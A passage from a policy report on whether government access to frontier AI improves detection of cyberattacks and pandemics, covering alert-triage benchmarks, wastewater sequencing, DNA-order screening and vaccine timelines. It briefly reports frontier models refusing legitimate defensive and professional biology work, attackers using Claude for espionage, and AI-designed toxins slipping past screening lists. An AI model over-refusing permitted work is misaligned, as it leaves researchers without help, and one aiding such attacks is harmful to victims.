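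False alarms were a bigger problem in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google and two American universities tested five older models on 51 scenarios. On logs from a DARPA exercise, every model recognised all five attacks in the alert-sorting task, but the models also flagged between 8% and 80% of the harmless blocks of log data. When a model identified a real attack, its explanation was usually accurate.

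None of these results comes from a government security team at work, but they suggest that most alert sorting doesn't require a frontier model. Smaller models often did as well as larger ones in Anand and colleagues' tests, and a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well as the main model in the four-agent design. A better model probably matters more for open-ended searches. In Chona and colleagues' test, Opus 4.6 found at least half the malicious events in five of 13 categories of attack, while none of the other four models did so in any category.

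### When an imperfect filter helps

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested whole detection systems on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Checking for a simple list of known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. A language model that reviewed alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks.

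Whether that is a good trade depends on how overloaded the analysts are. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten from real attacks, and can read 500. Reading at random, it would find one real alert every two days. A model that removes 90% of the false alarms and 35% of the real alerts would leave about 1,000, of which six or seven are real. The team could read half of these and would find about three real alerts a day, roughly six times as many as before.

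A team that could read 8,000 alerts a day would find eight of the ten without the model, but at most six or seven with it. In general, a filter helps when

**share of attacks it keeps × share of the remaining alerts that analysts can read > share of all alerts they could read without it**

Understaffed agencies therefore have more to gain from such a filter than well-staffed ones, provided that the real attacks it misses are no more serious than the ones it catches. But an attack that could shut down a power grid may well be subtle, and the filter could discard the alert for it.

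Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 judged only the rest. This system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57% in three fresh simulations. It found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it. When Canale tried the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found a red team's activity only once while keeping false alarms to ten a day. The simulated systems also all kept complete logs, which few real organisations do.

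### What the government's auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, consulted agencies, companies and academics for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). The report says that generative AI helps defenders search large amounts of network data quickly and find flaws in code, but that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what it can do in attack or defence. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also finds no widely accepted criteria, and predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term.

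Without agreed criteria, scores for the same model can differ widely. Chona and colleagues give Opus 4.6 a score of 3.8%, but MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports an average of 46% for it on Simbian's benchmark. The figures probably reflect different versions or scoring methods. The model failed in both cases, but an official's impression of how close it came to passing would depend heavily on which figure they saw. An agency buying a tool would learn more by testing it on the agency's own past incidents. GAO's policy options include checking such tools' output before and during use.

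Two of GAO's 16 options are for when the AI is wrong or unavailable. One is to require human authorisation for consequential actions that an AI system initiates. The other is to have a fallback for critical functions, such as rule-based software or manual procedures. GAO offers these options to policymakers without recommending any of them.

Requiring human approval slows the response to an attack, and attackers may exploit the delay. Industry witnesses warned the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that attackers using AI agents could move faster than humans respond. But automatic responses also cause damage. If Canale's best system isolated everything it flagged, its 5.8 false alarms a day would cut off about 2,100 legitimate users, devices or services a year. A sensible rule would let software isolate an office laptop, which someone can reconnect in minutes, but require a person's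 approval before it disconnects a hospital's patient monitors or a water plant's controls. Bono's trial suggests that the person should look at the evidence before seeing the AI's verdict.

The case for keeping a fallback is stronger, as some NSA analysts found when they lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. An agency that had relied on a model for years might no longer have enough people who could do the work by hand. GAO separately lists maintaining those skills as an option.

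Officials who use these tools are fairly cautious about them. Tyson Brooks, technical director of the NSA's AI Security Center, gave an informed opinion rather than a measurement in GovCIO Media's *AI Revolutionizes Cybersecurity by Doing What Humans Cannot*. He said that AI improves detection and response but can't replace human judgment, and that adding AI doesn't automatically make a system better.

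### Who can see an attack?

Better analysis helps only if somebody has the relevant data, and no single organisation has all of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests to their own models, and the accounts that send them | Events inside the victim's network; use of rival or downloaded models |
| Security companies | Logs and malware from their customers' networks | Organisations that aren't customers; what the attacker plans next |
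| Intelligence agencies | Some foreign adversaries' communications and plans | Most private networks at home; conversations with commercial AI models |

An AI developer can sometimes spot an attack before the victim does. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude model to do much of the hacking. CSIS cites that report as the well-known example of attackers coordinating AI agents. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its service. An intelligence agency with its own copy of Claude would not have seen those conversations. It would have needed a prompt warning from Anthropic, which in turn could have used anything the agency knew about the group.

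Intelligence agencies contribute mainly through the communications they intercept. A model that can translate and search these quickly could help them find an attack while it is still being planned, and no company could do the same work. This is the best argument for government access in this area, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because agencies have good reasons to keep their successes and failures secret.

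### A low-skilled attacker in February 2026

GAO describes a February 2026 attack that shows a better model can sometimes add little. An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services against a wide range of targets. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to break into several devices, which had weak passwords and no two-factor authentication.

GAO took the case from industry reporting and does not say who discovered the attack. The public evidence therefore comes from companies, though a government agency may also have known about the attack.

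Government access to a frontier model would probably not have changed the outcome. The attacker had stolen passwords and didn't need an unknown software flaw, so scanning code would not have helped. Two-factor authentication, which is decades old, would have made the passwords much less useful. An agency could also have used ordinary software to compare lists of stolen passwords with exposed devices, and had staff call the owners to warn them. A model monitoring the victims' networks might have detected the strange logins, but the victims or their security companies would have had to install it, and they had not even turned on two-factor authentication.

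Sharing information might have helped more. Because the attacker used several AI services, each developer may have seen only a few odd requests. Combining those requests with reports from the first victims could have revealed a pattern in time to protect later victims.

GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and the National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* calls for more effective sharing of threat intelligence. CSIS proposes a national system for tracking breaches, which would help defenders recognise similar attacks and identify who is behind them. CISA would lead the design, and a new federally funded research centre would take over routine data collection. Gold Eagle collects software flaws rather than reports of break-ins.

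Each party has reasons not to share information. Companies worry about lawsuits and regulators, agencies want to protect their sources, and AI developers hold private conversations, mostly those of innocent customers. But much of what a defender needs is less sensitive, such as the address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a piece of malware. A developer could share those without handing over its users' conversations, and an agency could often share them without revealing how it learned them.

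### Models that no developer watches

The first row of the table doesn't cover an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, and the model might not refuse to help. Kassianik and colleagues also had each model attempt 39 hacking puzzles, three times per puzzle. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none and solved 86.4%.

Refusals can also stop legitimate defenders, though less often. Fable 5 refused at some point in five of its 93 attempts at the defensive questions. This is one practical reason to give vetted government teams less restricted versions.

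Cheap models have also become much more useful to attackers. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports research from XBOW, a security company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Early in 2026, mid-tier models got lost in moderately complex tasks, but by August most could finish them, including the open-weight GLM-5.2. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that because these models cost less, users can run them for longer, and the models sometimes overtake a frontier model as a result.

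Extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. When Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per hacking puzzle, its success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its budget for investigating a break-in, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. A hacker can keep trying until something works and will know when it has, while an investigator who has overlooked the important log entry may keep searching in the wrong place. This comparison uses one model and one old defensive exercise, so it is suggestive at best.

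As more attackers switch to models they run themselves, developers' threat reports will cover a shrinking share of attacks, and a fall in reported misuse could just mean that attackers have switched. Defenders will have to rely more on evidence that doesn't depend on which model the attacker used, such as unusual logins, large file transfers and intercepted messages. Security companies and victims hold most of the evidence on logins and file transfers, and intelligence agencies hold most of the intercepted messages.

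## Would frontier AI detect a pandemic earlier?

Computers usually record something as soon as an intruder breaks into a network, even if nobody reads the logs. But an outbreak of a new virus can grow for weeks without leaving any record, because infected people may feel well for days, see no doctor and take no test. Earlier detection would give governments more time to isolate patients, warn hospitals and start work on a vaccine, though it wouldn't prevent a biological attack.

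### How outbreaks come to light now

Outbreaks often come to light when a clinician notices something odd, such as several patients with the same unexplained pneumonia. Laboratories then test for likely causes, mostly with PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. *Metagenomics*, by SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on biological threats, compares PCR to searching a document for one word. PCR is quick and cheap, but it finds only the genetic sequence it was designed to look for. It can therefore miss a new virus, and an attacker could design one that doesn't match any existing test.

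Sewage can reveal infections that clinics miss, because people shed many viruses whether or not they see a doctor. In Belgium, levels of the Covid-19 virus in wastewater rose up to a week before reported cases did, according to *Sequencing the wastewater virome*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, has run a national wastewater system since 2020. It produced some of the first detections of the Omicron variants in 2021, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. But Adalja, Cicero and colleagues (2026) explain in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* that most American programmes use PCR to look for diseases they expect, such as measles and influenza.

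The hardest pathogen to notice would spread widely before making many people ill, as Covid-19 did to some extent. The first confirmed American patient flew home to Washington state on 15 January 2020 without knowing he was infected. CBS News reports that officials still don't know whether he was really the first, because nobody was testing passengers or aircraft wastewater.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modelled three ways to find an unknown disease in a population resembling deployed troops: watching for symptoms, using wearable sensors, and continuously sequencing environmental samples. Environmental sampling improved detection most for a virus like the original Covid-19 strain. Its advantage over watching for symptoms shrank when the disease spread very easily, when infected people quickly became infectious,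 or when nearly all of them became visibly ill.

### From a sewage sample to an alarm

Unlike PCR, metagenomic sequencing doesn't need a target chosen in advance. The largest American network that uses it on wastewater is CASPER, a group of university, government and private laboratories that includes SecureBio.

First, a sampling machine collects small amounts of sewage over about 24 hours. One sample can cover a million people, but only about 1 in 10,000 of CASPER's sequences comes from a human virus. Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers.

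Next, a laboratory extracts the genetic material, concentrates the viruses and breaks everything into short fragments. A sequencing machine turns each fragment into a "read", a string of the letters that make up the genetic code. CASPER usually generates about a billion pairs of reads per sample.

Software then compares the reads with databases of known genomes and automatically raises an alert if it finds a dangerous pathogen. To look for engineered pathogens, the software searches for chimeras, which are reads that join pieces of genetic code not normally found together. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes another program that then examines the genetic code around a suspicious read. This can show whether the read belongs to a modified virus or to something harmless, such as a laboratory product.

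*High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends confirming an unexpected result by taking another sample and checking it with a different method, such as a PCR test for the suspicious sequence. If these checks confirm the result, the laboratory warns public health officials, who decide whether to investigate, tell hospitals or make an announcement.

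### Which steps need a frontier model?

The best evidence that a frontier model helps comes from reviewing reads that the software has already flagged. As SecureBio sequenced more wastewater, its experts could no longer keep up with the flags. It now gives frontier models the flagged reads, notes on what they might be, a tool for searching genetic databases and written criteria (SecureBio, 2026). The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%.

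This is defensive uplift in a working system. But in its announcement, SecureBio measures labour, not how much sooner the system finds anything or how often the models dismiss a flag they should have kept. As with the email filter in Bono's trial, no expert would recheck a flag the models wrongly dismissed.

Frontier models are poorly suited to reading all the genetic code in a sample, so cheaper software has to narrow the search first. A typical CASPER sample contains about 300 billion letters of code. If a general model processed the code in three-letter pieces and cost $1 per million pieces (both figures are invented), reading one sample would cost $100,000, far more than sequencing it.

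Specialised biological models could do some of that narrowing. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on genetic sequences from wastewater to predict what normally comes next. A sequence it predicts badly is unusual and may deserve attention. In an early test with 5,000 sequences from each source, the model clearly separated wastewater sequences from mouse DNA, human DNA and random letters. But the test didn't include a new virus. An engineered virus would probably share most of its genetic code with a natural one, so it might look much more like ordinary wastewater sequences than mouse DNA does.

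*Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) gives a good reason to develop such models. Standard software compares each read with a reference genome, so it may systematically miss variants that differ greatly from that genome. The paper also criticises the software for taking one to two hours per sample, but this matters less for early warning because CASPER normally takes two weeks to get from a sample to a usable result.

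Ordinary programming still produces large gains. SecureBio's chimera search slowed from seconds to hours as the data grew, and its programmers cut it to a few minutes by removing inefficiencies.

Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* describes how all these tools might be combined. An anomaly detector would scan billions of reads a day and flag a few hundred. A protein model would predict the shape of the protein each one encodes, and an AI agent would investigate the results. The agent might notice that an unfamiliar sequence encodes something shaped like haemagglutinin, the protein that influenza viruses use to infect cells. This could catch a virus whose genetic sequence looks new but whose proteins work in a familiar way.

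Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of frontier models, specialised models and standard software at this task. Researchers could compare them by hiding sequencing reads from several engineered viruses in real wastewater data, then counting how many viruses each tool found, how many false alarms it raised and what it cost. SecureBio plans to have its own staff and outside consultants try to defeat its detection system, which might produce some of this evidence.

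### How many reads, and how many days?

No analysis can find a virus that is missing from the data. On average,

**expected reads from the pathogen = total reads × pathogen's share of them**

A virus's share of sequencing reads depends on how many people are infected, how much virus they shed and what else is in the sewage. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for virus detection and monitoring*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) estimated this share by combining sequencing data with local infection rates. For a week in which 1% of people caught Covid-19, their estimates ranged from 0.38 to 240 reads per billion, depending on which study's data they used. The costs below are for one site and assume that it takes 100 viral reads to detect a virus.

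| Source of the wastewater data | Covid-19 reads per billion at 1% weekly infection | Yearly cost to detect a similar virus by the time 1% have had it | Yearly cost to detect it by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, highest share | 240 | $144,000 | $2 million |
| Southern California | about 60 | $271,000 | $6.9 million |
| Ohio, lowest share | 0.38 | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

Grimm and colleagues think differences in sewers and laboratory methods explain much of this 600-fold range. A frontier model given a billion reads from the Ohio study would probably have had no Covid-19 reads to analyse, even if 1% of the population had caught it that week. Stomach viruses are easier to find. Detecting a virus like norovirus by the time 1% of people had caught it would cost between $52,200 and $141,000 a year.

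Costs have probably fallen since those samples were taken between 2020 and 2022. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that finding Covid-19 in one sample of city wastewater costs about $1,000 in sequencing when one person in 1,000 is infected.

While an outbreak grows exponentially, a second formula converts earlier detection into days:

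**time gained = doubling time × log₂(infections at the later detection ÷ infections at the earlier one)**

If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak at 0.1% of the population instead of 1% gains about 17 days (5 × log₂(10)). With a three-day doubling time, the gain is only 10 days. In a city of a million people, 0.1% still means 1,000 infections, so detection at that level may come too late for contact tracing to stop the outbreak. *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* accepts this but argues that learning of a stealthy pathogen even after 1% of people have had it would be far better than not learning of it.

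When half as many people are infected, finding the same number of pathogen reads takes about twice as much sequencing. Each doubling of sequencing therefore allows detection earlier by the time infections take to double. This makes it possible to compare AI with other improvements.

| Improvement | Days gained if infections double every five days |
|---|---|
| Double the amount of sequencing | 5 |
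| Cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to 3 | 11 |
| Recognise a new virus from 10 reads instead of 100 | about 17 |
| Use aircraft wastewater with 13 times the share of virus | about 18, less if too few infected people fly |
| Use AI so that the same experts can review flags from five times as many reads | up to 12, but none until somebody pays for the extra reads |

The last row is based on SecureBio's 80% reduction in workload, and assumes that flags increase in proportion to reads and that the models miss nothing. Better AI is most promising in the third row, where recognising a threat from a tenth as many reads would help as much as a tenfold increase in the sequencing budget. However, no one has shown that frontier models can do this, and the existing chimera search can already flag individual reads from some engineered viruses.

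The aircraft figure comes from samples that McLaren's team collected at Boston's airport and a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses were typically about 13 times as abundant in the aircraft wastewater as in the plant's, which would reduce the $1,000 sequencing cost to about $75. The analysis covered only four days at one airport in December 2023, and an aircraft sample represents far fewer people than a city's sewage, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection.

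*A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) used data from England and Wales to compare sampling between 25% and 50% of aircraft with testing patients in intensive care. Here too, aircraft sampling did better. For a virus like Covid-19, it gave a warning 22 to 26 days sooner, when there were 22 to 43 times fewer cases. Those numbers imply that infections double about every five days, which fits the formula above. The gain comes from where people look for the virus and doesn't depend on a frontier model.

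### What the running programmes have found

CASPER has the most relevant results. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. CASPER's measurements of Covid-19, influenza and RSV (another common respiratory virus) rose and fell with those from clinics and targeted tests.

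The network's most impressive finding so far is a single measles case among more than a million people in the Chicago area. By March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio points out that this count doesn't show how sensitive the system is, because nobody has worked out how many measles cases it missed in the areas it monitored. Measles is also a known virus, which a cheap PCR test can find.

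Sequencing gives more detail than a positive test. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport, and the sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use. Someone had probably been vaccinated abroad shortly before flying in. If officials had known only that mumps was present, they might have looked for an outbreak that didn't exist.

SecureBio also collects nasal swabs from volunteers in Boston, because swabs pick up many respiratory viruses that are hard to find in wastewater (*Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*). The programme had collected more than 16,000 swabs by March and had identified over a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. Another American project, described in Lungfish's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), sequences wastewater from 30 sites in 11 states every week and passes the results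 to health departments.

The CDC's traveller programme is much larger, but its published results mostly concern known diseases. More than a million arriving passengers have volunteered, and the agency has tested over 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. The CDC says it reported the first two detections of a new influenza strain, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before anyone else published a sequence. That lead is useful for updating tests and vaccines, but other laboratories may already have had the strain and not yet published it.

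The CDC wants to build Biothreat Radar, a system that would use metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry and return results within 24 hours. The agency's 2027 budget request includes money for the system but would cut overall funding for genomic surveillance. Adalja and colleagues report that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025 and received $155 million in 2026, while the request for 2027 is $70 million. The old budget paid for about 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. If coverage fell in proportion to funding, it would drop to about 9% under the 2027 request.

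Emergency pandemic funds paid for much of this wastewater surveillance and are running out. The Washington Examiner reported in May that the programme needed new money from Congress to continue (*CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*, 2026). By late June, state health departments were planning for gaps in their grants from the autumn, according to The Sick Times (*Wastewater testing is vital for public health*, 2026).

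Britain's health service has worked with the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore to diagnose severe respiratory illness by metagenomics, according to rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*. This tests people already in hospital, so it could identify an unknown pathogen sooner but would not find one spreading among healthy people. Britain also has a metagenomic surveillance programme, mSCAPE, which American researchers consider promising. Reddy and colleagues' estimates for aircraft sampling come from simulations, and Britain has yet to supply comparable evidence of detections from wastewater.

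### AI that scans news and health records

Some warning systems look for signs of disease in text. HealthMap, which collects and filters online reports, picked up an early "cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown etiology" in China that turned out to be Covid-19. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) cites this as an example of successful AI surveillance. But its source is from 2008, so it can explain how HealthMap works but isn't evidence of how well it did in the pandemic. The account also omits the number of false alarms, so readers can't tell whether an official who acted on every HealthMap alert would have done more good than harm.

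Even one false alarm a week would add up to more than 1,000 over 20 years, a period that might contain one or two pandemics. Officials would need a way to dismiss the false alarms without dismissing a warning of a real pandemic.

Frontier models should be better than older software at translating local news, merging ten articles about the same event and noticing that a "mystery illness" was food poisoning. A model that could search medical records might also spot patients with similar symptoms at different hospitals. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects AI to find unusual patterns across fragmented data on human, animal and plant health. These uses are plausible, but there is much less evidence for them than for SecureBio's use of models to sort flags.

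Better AI also can't detect an outbreak from news reports or medical records until somebody falls ill and a doctor, relative or journalist writes something down. HealthMap could report a cluster of pneumonia only because people in China had already noticed it. If a pathogen spread for weeks before causing symptoms, such a system couldn't detect it during those weeks.

### Is the model the bottleneck?

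The Commission says realising AI's defensive potential will require secure access to state-of-the-art systems, along with biological data and trained staff. Grimm likewise wants the CDC to work with AI companies to use frontier models internally. But he says the bottlenecks for large-scale metagenomic surveillance are samples and sustained funding, and the evidence from working programmes supports him.

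SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week, but the cost of materials kept it well below that, according to its *Building a Three-Day Early Warning*. A $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation will help it use that capacity and cut the time between sample and result from 14 days to three. The laboratory already used AI to sort its flags, and most of the time saved should come from faster transport, more automated laboratory work and better-organised data processing.

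The grant gives SecureBio a financial link to OpenAI, whose models it also evaluates for biological risk. SecureBio says a separate team does the evaluations and the money can't influence them. SecureBio's account of the bottleneck is more credible because an AI developer might not like to hear it.

Sequencing doesn't require enormous sums. Adalja and colleagues report that a programme in Houston can run metagenomic tests for as little as $500 per sample. At two samples a week, that is $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million a year for 1,000 sites. By McLaren's estimate, a $500 test would probably include too little sequencing to detect a virus like Covid-19 until well over one person in 1,000 was infected. It would still cover pathogens that no PCR test targets.

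Grimm's more ambitious plan would cost up to $100 million a year. It would spend $44 million on swabs at 20 airports, which his simulations suggest would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. It would spend another $10 million on testing wastewater at six airports, which would detect the virus before 0.04% of air travellers had caught it. Air travellers may be infected earlier than everyone else. By the formula above, detecting the virus at 0.015% rather than 0.04% gains about seven days when infections double every five days.

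Poor data sharing can waste time even after a laboratory has found something. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programmes don't routinely pass their results to the nearest city, and that the Pentagon and the CDC run largely separate systems. They attribute this to governance rather than technology. CASPER has published 1.3 trillion reads that outside researchers can analyse, but according to rebuilding.tech, the CDC's traveller programme leaves out information such as where a flight came from. Publishing more carries a privacy risk because sewage contains human DNA, which laboratories need to remove first.

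A frontier model could help most with staff shortages. Few public health workers know how to interpret metagenomic results, and experts who spend their days checking flagged results have no time to improve the system. But a model can't collect swabs, repair a sampling machine or visit a hospital.

The last obstacle is officials' willingness to act. In 2025 a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of the Covid-19 virus alongside apparently synthetic material and could not rule out something malicious. Its report, full of jargon and unlabelled diagrams, reached health leaders just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to work out that the material was laboratory contamination. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) uses the case to argue that officials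 need agreed rules for judging such a report, passing it on and responding in proportion. The paper promotes its own framework for this, but the problem it describes predates metagenomics.

BioWatch, a US government programme that has tested city air for biological agents for more than two decades, lost the trust of local officials partly because of false positives. In 2024, sudden detections of H5 bird flu in wastewater set off expensive investigations, which traced the virus to milk processing and the washing of farm vehicles. The tests had correctly found the virus but couldn't show whether it came from people or cows.

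A frontier model might have shortened the 2025 scare by comparing the sequence with common laboratory materials and explaining the result in plain English. It could also consider where a pathogen was found. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives the example that anthrax in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, is expected because the bacterium occurs naturally there, but Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. Someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies alerting hospitals and who has the authority to do it. If officials argue about this for a week while infections double every five days, the outbreak grows more than 2.6-fold.

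PulseNet, an American network that links cases of food poisoning, is a successful precedent for preparing people along with the technology. It introduced genome sequencing gradually, with shared methods and trained staff in each state. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites an estimate that PulseNet prevents 270,000 illnesses and saves $500 million a year.

Government agencies would need only limited access to frontier models for this work. A small team could use one to sort flags, draft reports and check unusual sequences, and outside groups such as SecureBio can do the same for any data the government publishes. An agency has a stronger case for its own access when it can't share the data, as with wastewater from military bases, where the Pentagon already has a project to look for engineered pathogens. An agency might also need a model with fewer biological safeguards if the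 ordinary one refused to examine suspicious sequences, although SecureBio hasn't reported that problem.

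## Can governments with AI prevent or contain a biological attack?

An early warning of an outbreak comes after an attacker has released the pathogen, and it saves lives only if a government can act on it. Governments would do better to stop attackers from obtaining the DNA they need. If that fails, governments need vaccines and drugs, and they need to know whether the release was deliberate, because another might follow. AI can help with all of this, but the slowest steps mostly depend on laws, factories, clinical trials and diplomacy.

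### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that builds it from the sequence they send. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the best point at which to stop an attacker. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a few companies make complex genes.

A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. The list is the weak point, because AI design tools can now produce a protein that functions like a known toxin but has a different genetic sequence. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that, in a test, not all existing screening tools could reliably detect such redesigned sequences, and that the project then produced patches. The Bipartisan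 Commission on Biodefense writes that most commercial screening programs failed in this research, and does not mention the patches.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that list-based screening will fail against future AI designs. The alternative is to predict what a sequence would do, whatever it looks like. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that two screening organisations, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using an OpenAI biology model in their work. At the launch in May 2026, however, Fourth Eon's chief scientist was "excited to test" the model, so testing was still only planned. Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content, so that DNA companies could recognise AI-designed sequences, but this would help only with designs from tools that add the watermark.

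The number of companies that screen orders probably matters more than the quality of the software. IFP estimates that about 80% of companies must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, and that this is enough only if attackers can't tell which companies don't screen. In a hypothetical example, if the software catches 90% of dangerous orders and 80% of companies use it, they would stop 72% of attackers who choose a company at random. Better AI that caught 99% would raise that to 79%, but a law that made every company use the old software would raise it to 90%.

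Passing such a law is the slowest step. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, GEN, 2026). In August, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) was still recommending a mandate. It also recommends that sellers check who buys benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Congress could enact all of these measures even if no government agency had a frontier model.

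### Who gets the biology models?

The most capable models increasingly refuse to help with advanced biology unless the developer has approved the user. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company's Fable models block professional biology and drug-development questions, so most researchers in those fields have to use its less capable Opus models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. A government vaccine team may therefore need special access, though a vaccine company may need it just as much.

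OpenAI's arrangement is the most developed. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and on 29 May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved outside developers free use of the model to build defensive tools. At the same time, it opened the model to selected American and allied government teams with approved public health or biodefence work (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). It already had deployments at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories and a $200 million Pentagon pilot, according to R&D World.

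OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out the controls on government users. Each team works on a defined task with named or otherwise authorised users, experts review the model's scientific output, and OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access. The rules exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have also been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

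In July, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a similar effort in *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). They had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year, and Isomorphic has set up a team to design drugs for governments and non-profits during outbreaks.

| Developer or laboratory | Who gets access | Defensive tasks | Controls | What it has reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
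| OpenAI | Vetted developers; selected US and allied government teams | DNA screening, outbreak planning, vaccine and drug research | Approved tasks and users; expert review; access can be withdrawn | Partners and aims, but no measured gain in biodefence |
| Anthropic | First participants in a life-science programme for Mythos models, built with the US government | Life-science research in general | Verification of users; Fable blocks professional biology | Faster protein-design software |
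| Google DeepMind and Isomorphic | Trusted researchers; governments and non-profits in outbreaks | Vaccine and drug design | Selection of partners; monitoring and other safeguards | Partnerships, but no measured gain in biodefence |
| Lawrence Livermore | Its own scientists, working with OpenAI | Choosing and testing possible countermeasures | OpenAI's terms for government users | Still examining how the model can help |

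The clearest measured result comes from Anthropic, where an internal Claude model rewrote more than 30 open-source programs that predict or design biological molecules. The work took just under four weeks and made the programs about four times faster on average (Anthropic, *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling*, 2026). In an earlier experiment, Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. Anthropic is releasing the faster code publicly, so a government laboratory can use it without access to the model that wrote it.

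Other AI work at these companies could help biodefence indirectly. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes drug-development partnerships for ordinary medicine, but a company that learns to find drugs faster could use the same methods in an outbreak. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to connect GPT-Rosalind to its own system for screening modified enzymes. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to combine many such tools for tasks ranging from planning an experiment to running it on automated equipment.

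Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining whether AI could help it choose stronger candidates and connect simulations with laboratory results. A useful test would give two similar teams the same pathogen, let only one use the model, and compare how long each took to find a candidate that worked in animals.

### From genetic sequence to vaccine

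The usual target for vaccine speed is the 100 Days Mission, which aims to develop and start using vaccines, treatments and tests within about 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine research, promotes the mission and is one of the organisations with access to GPT-Rosalind.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, shows where the time goes.

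| Step | Dates | Days | Where AI might save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From published genome to vaccine design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 | Almost none left to save |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January – 16 March | 63 | Production planning and paperwork |
| Early trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | Trial design and data analysis |
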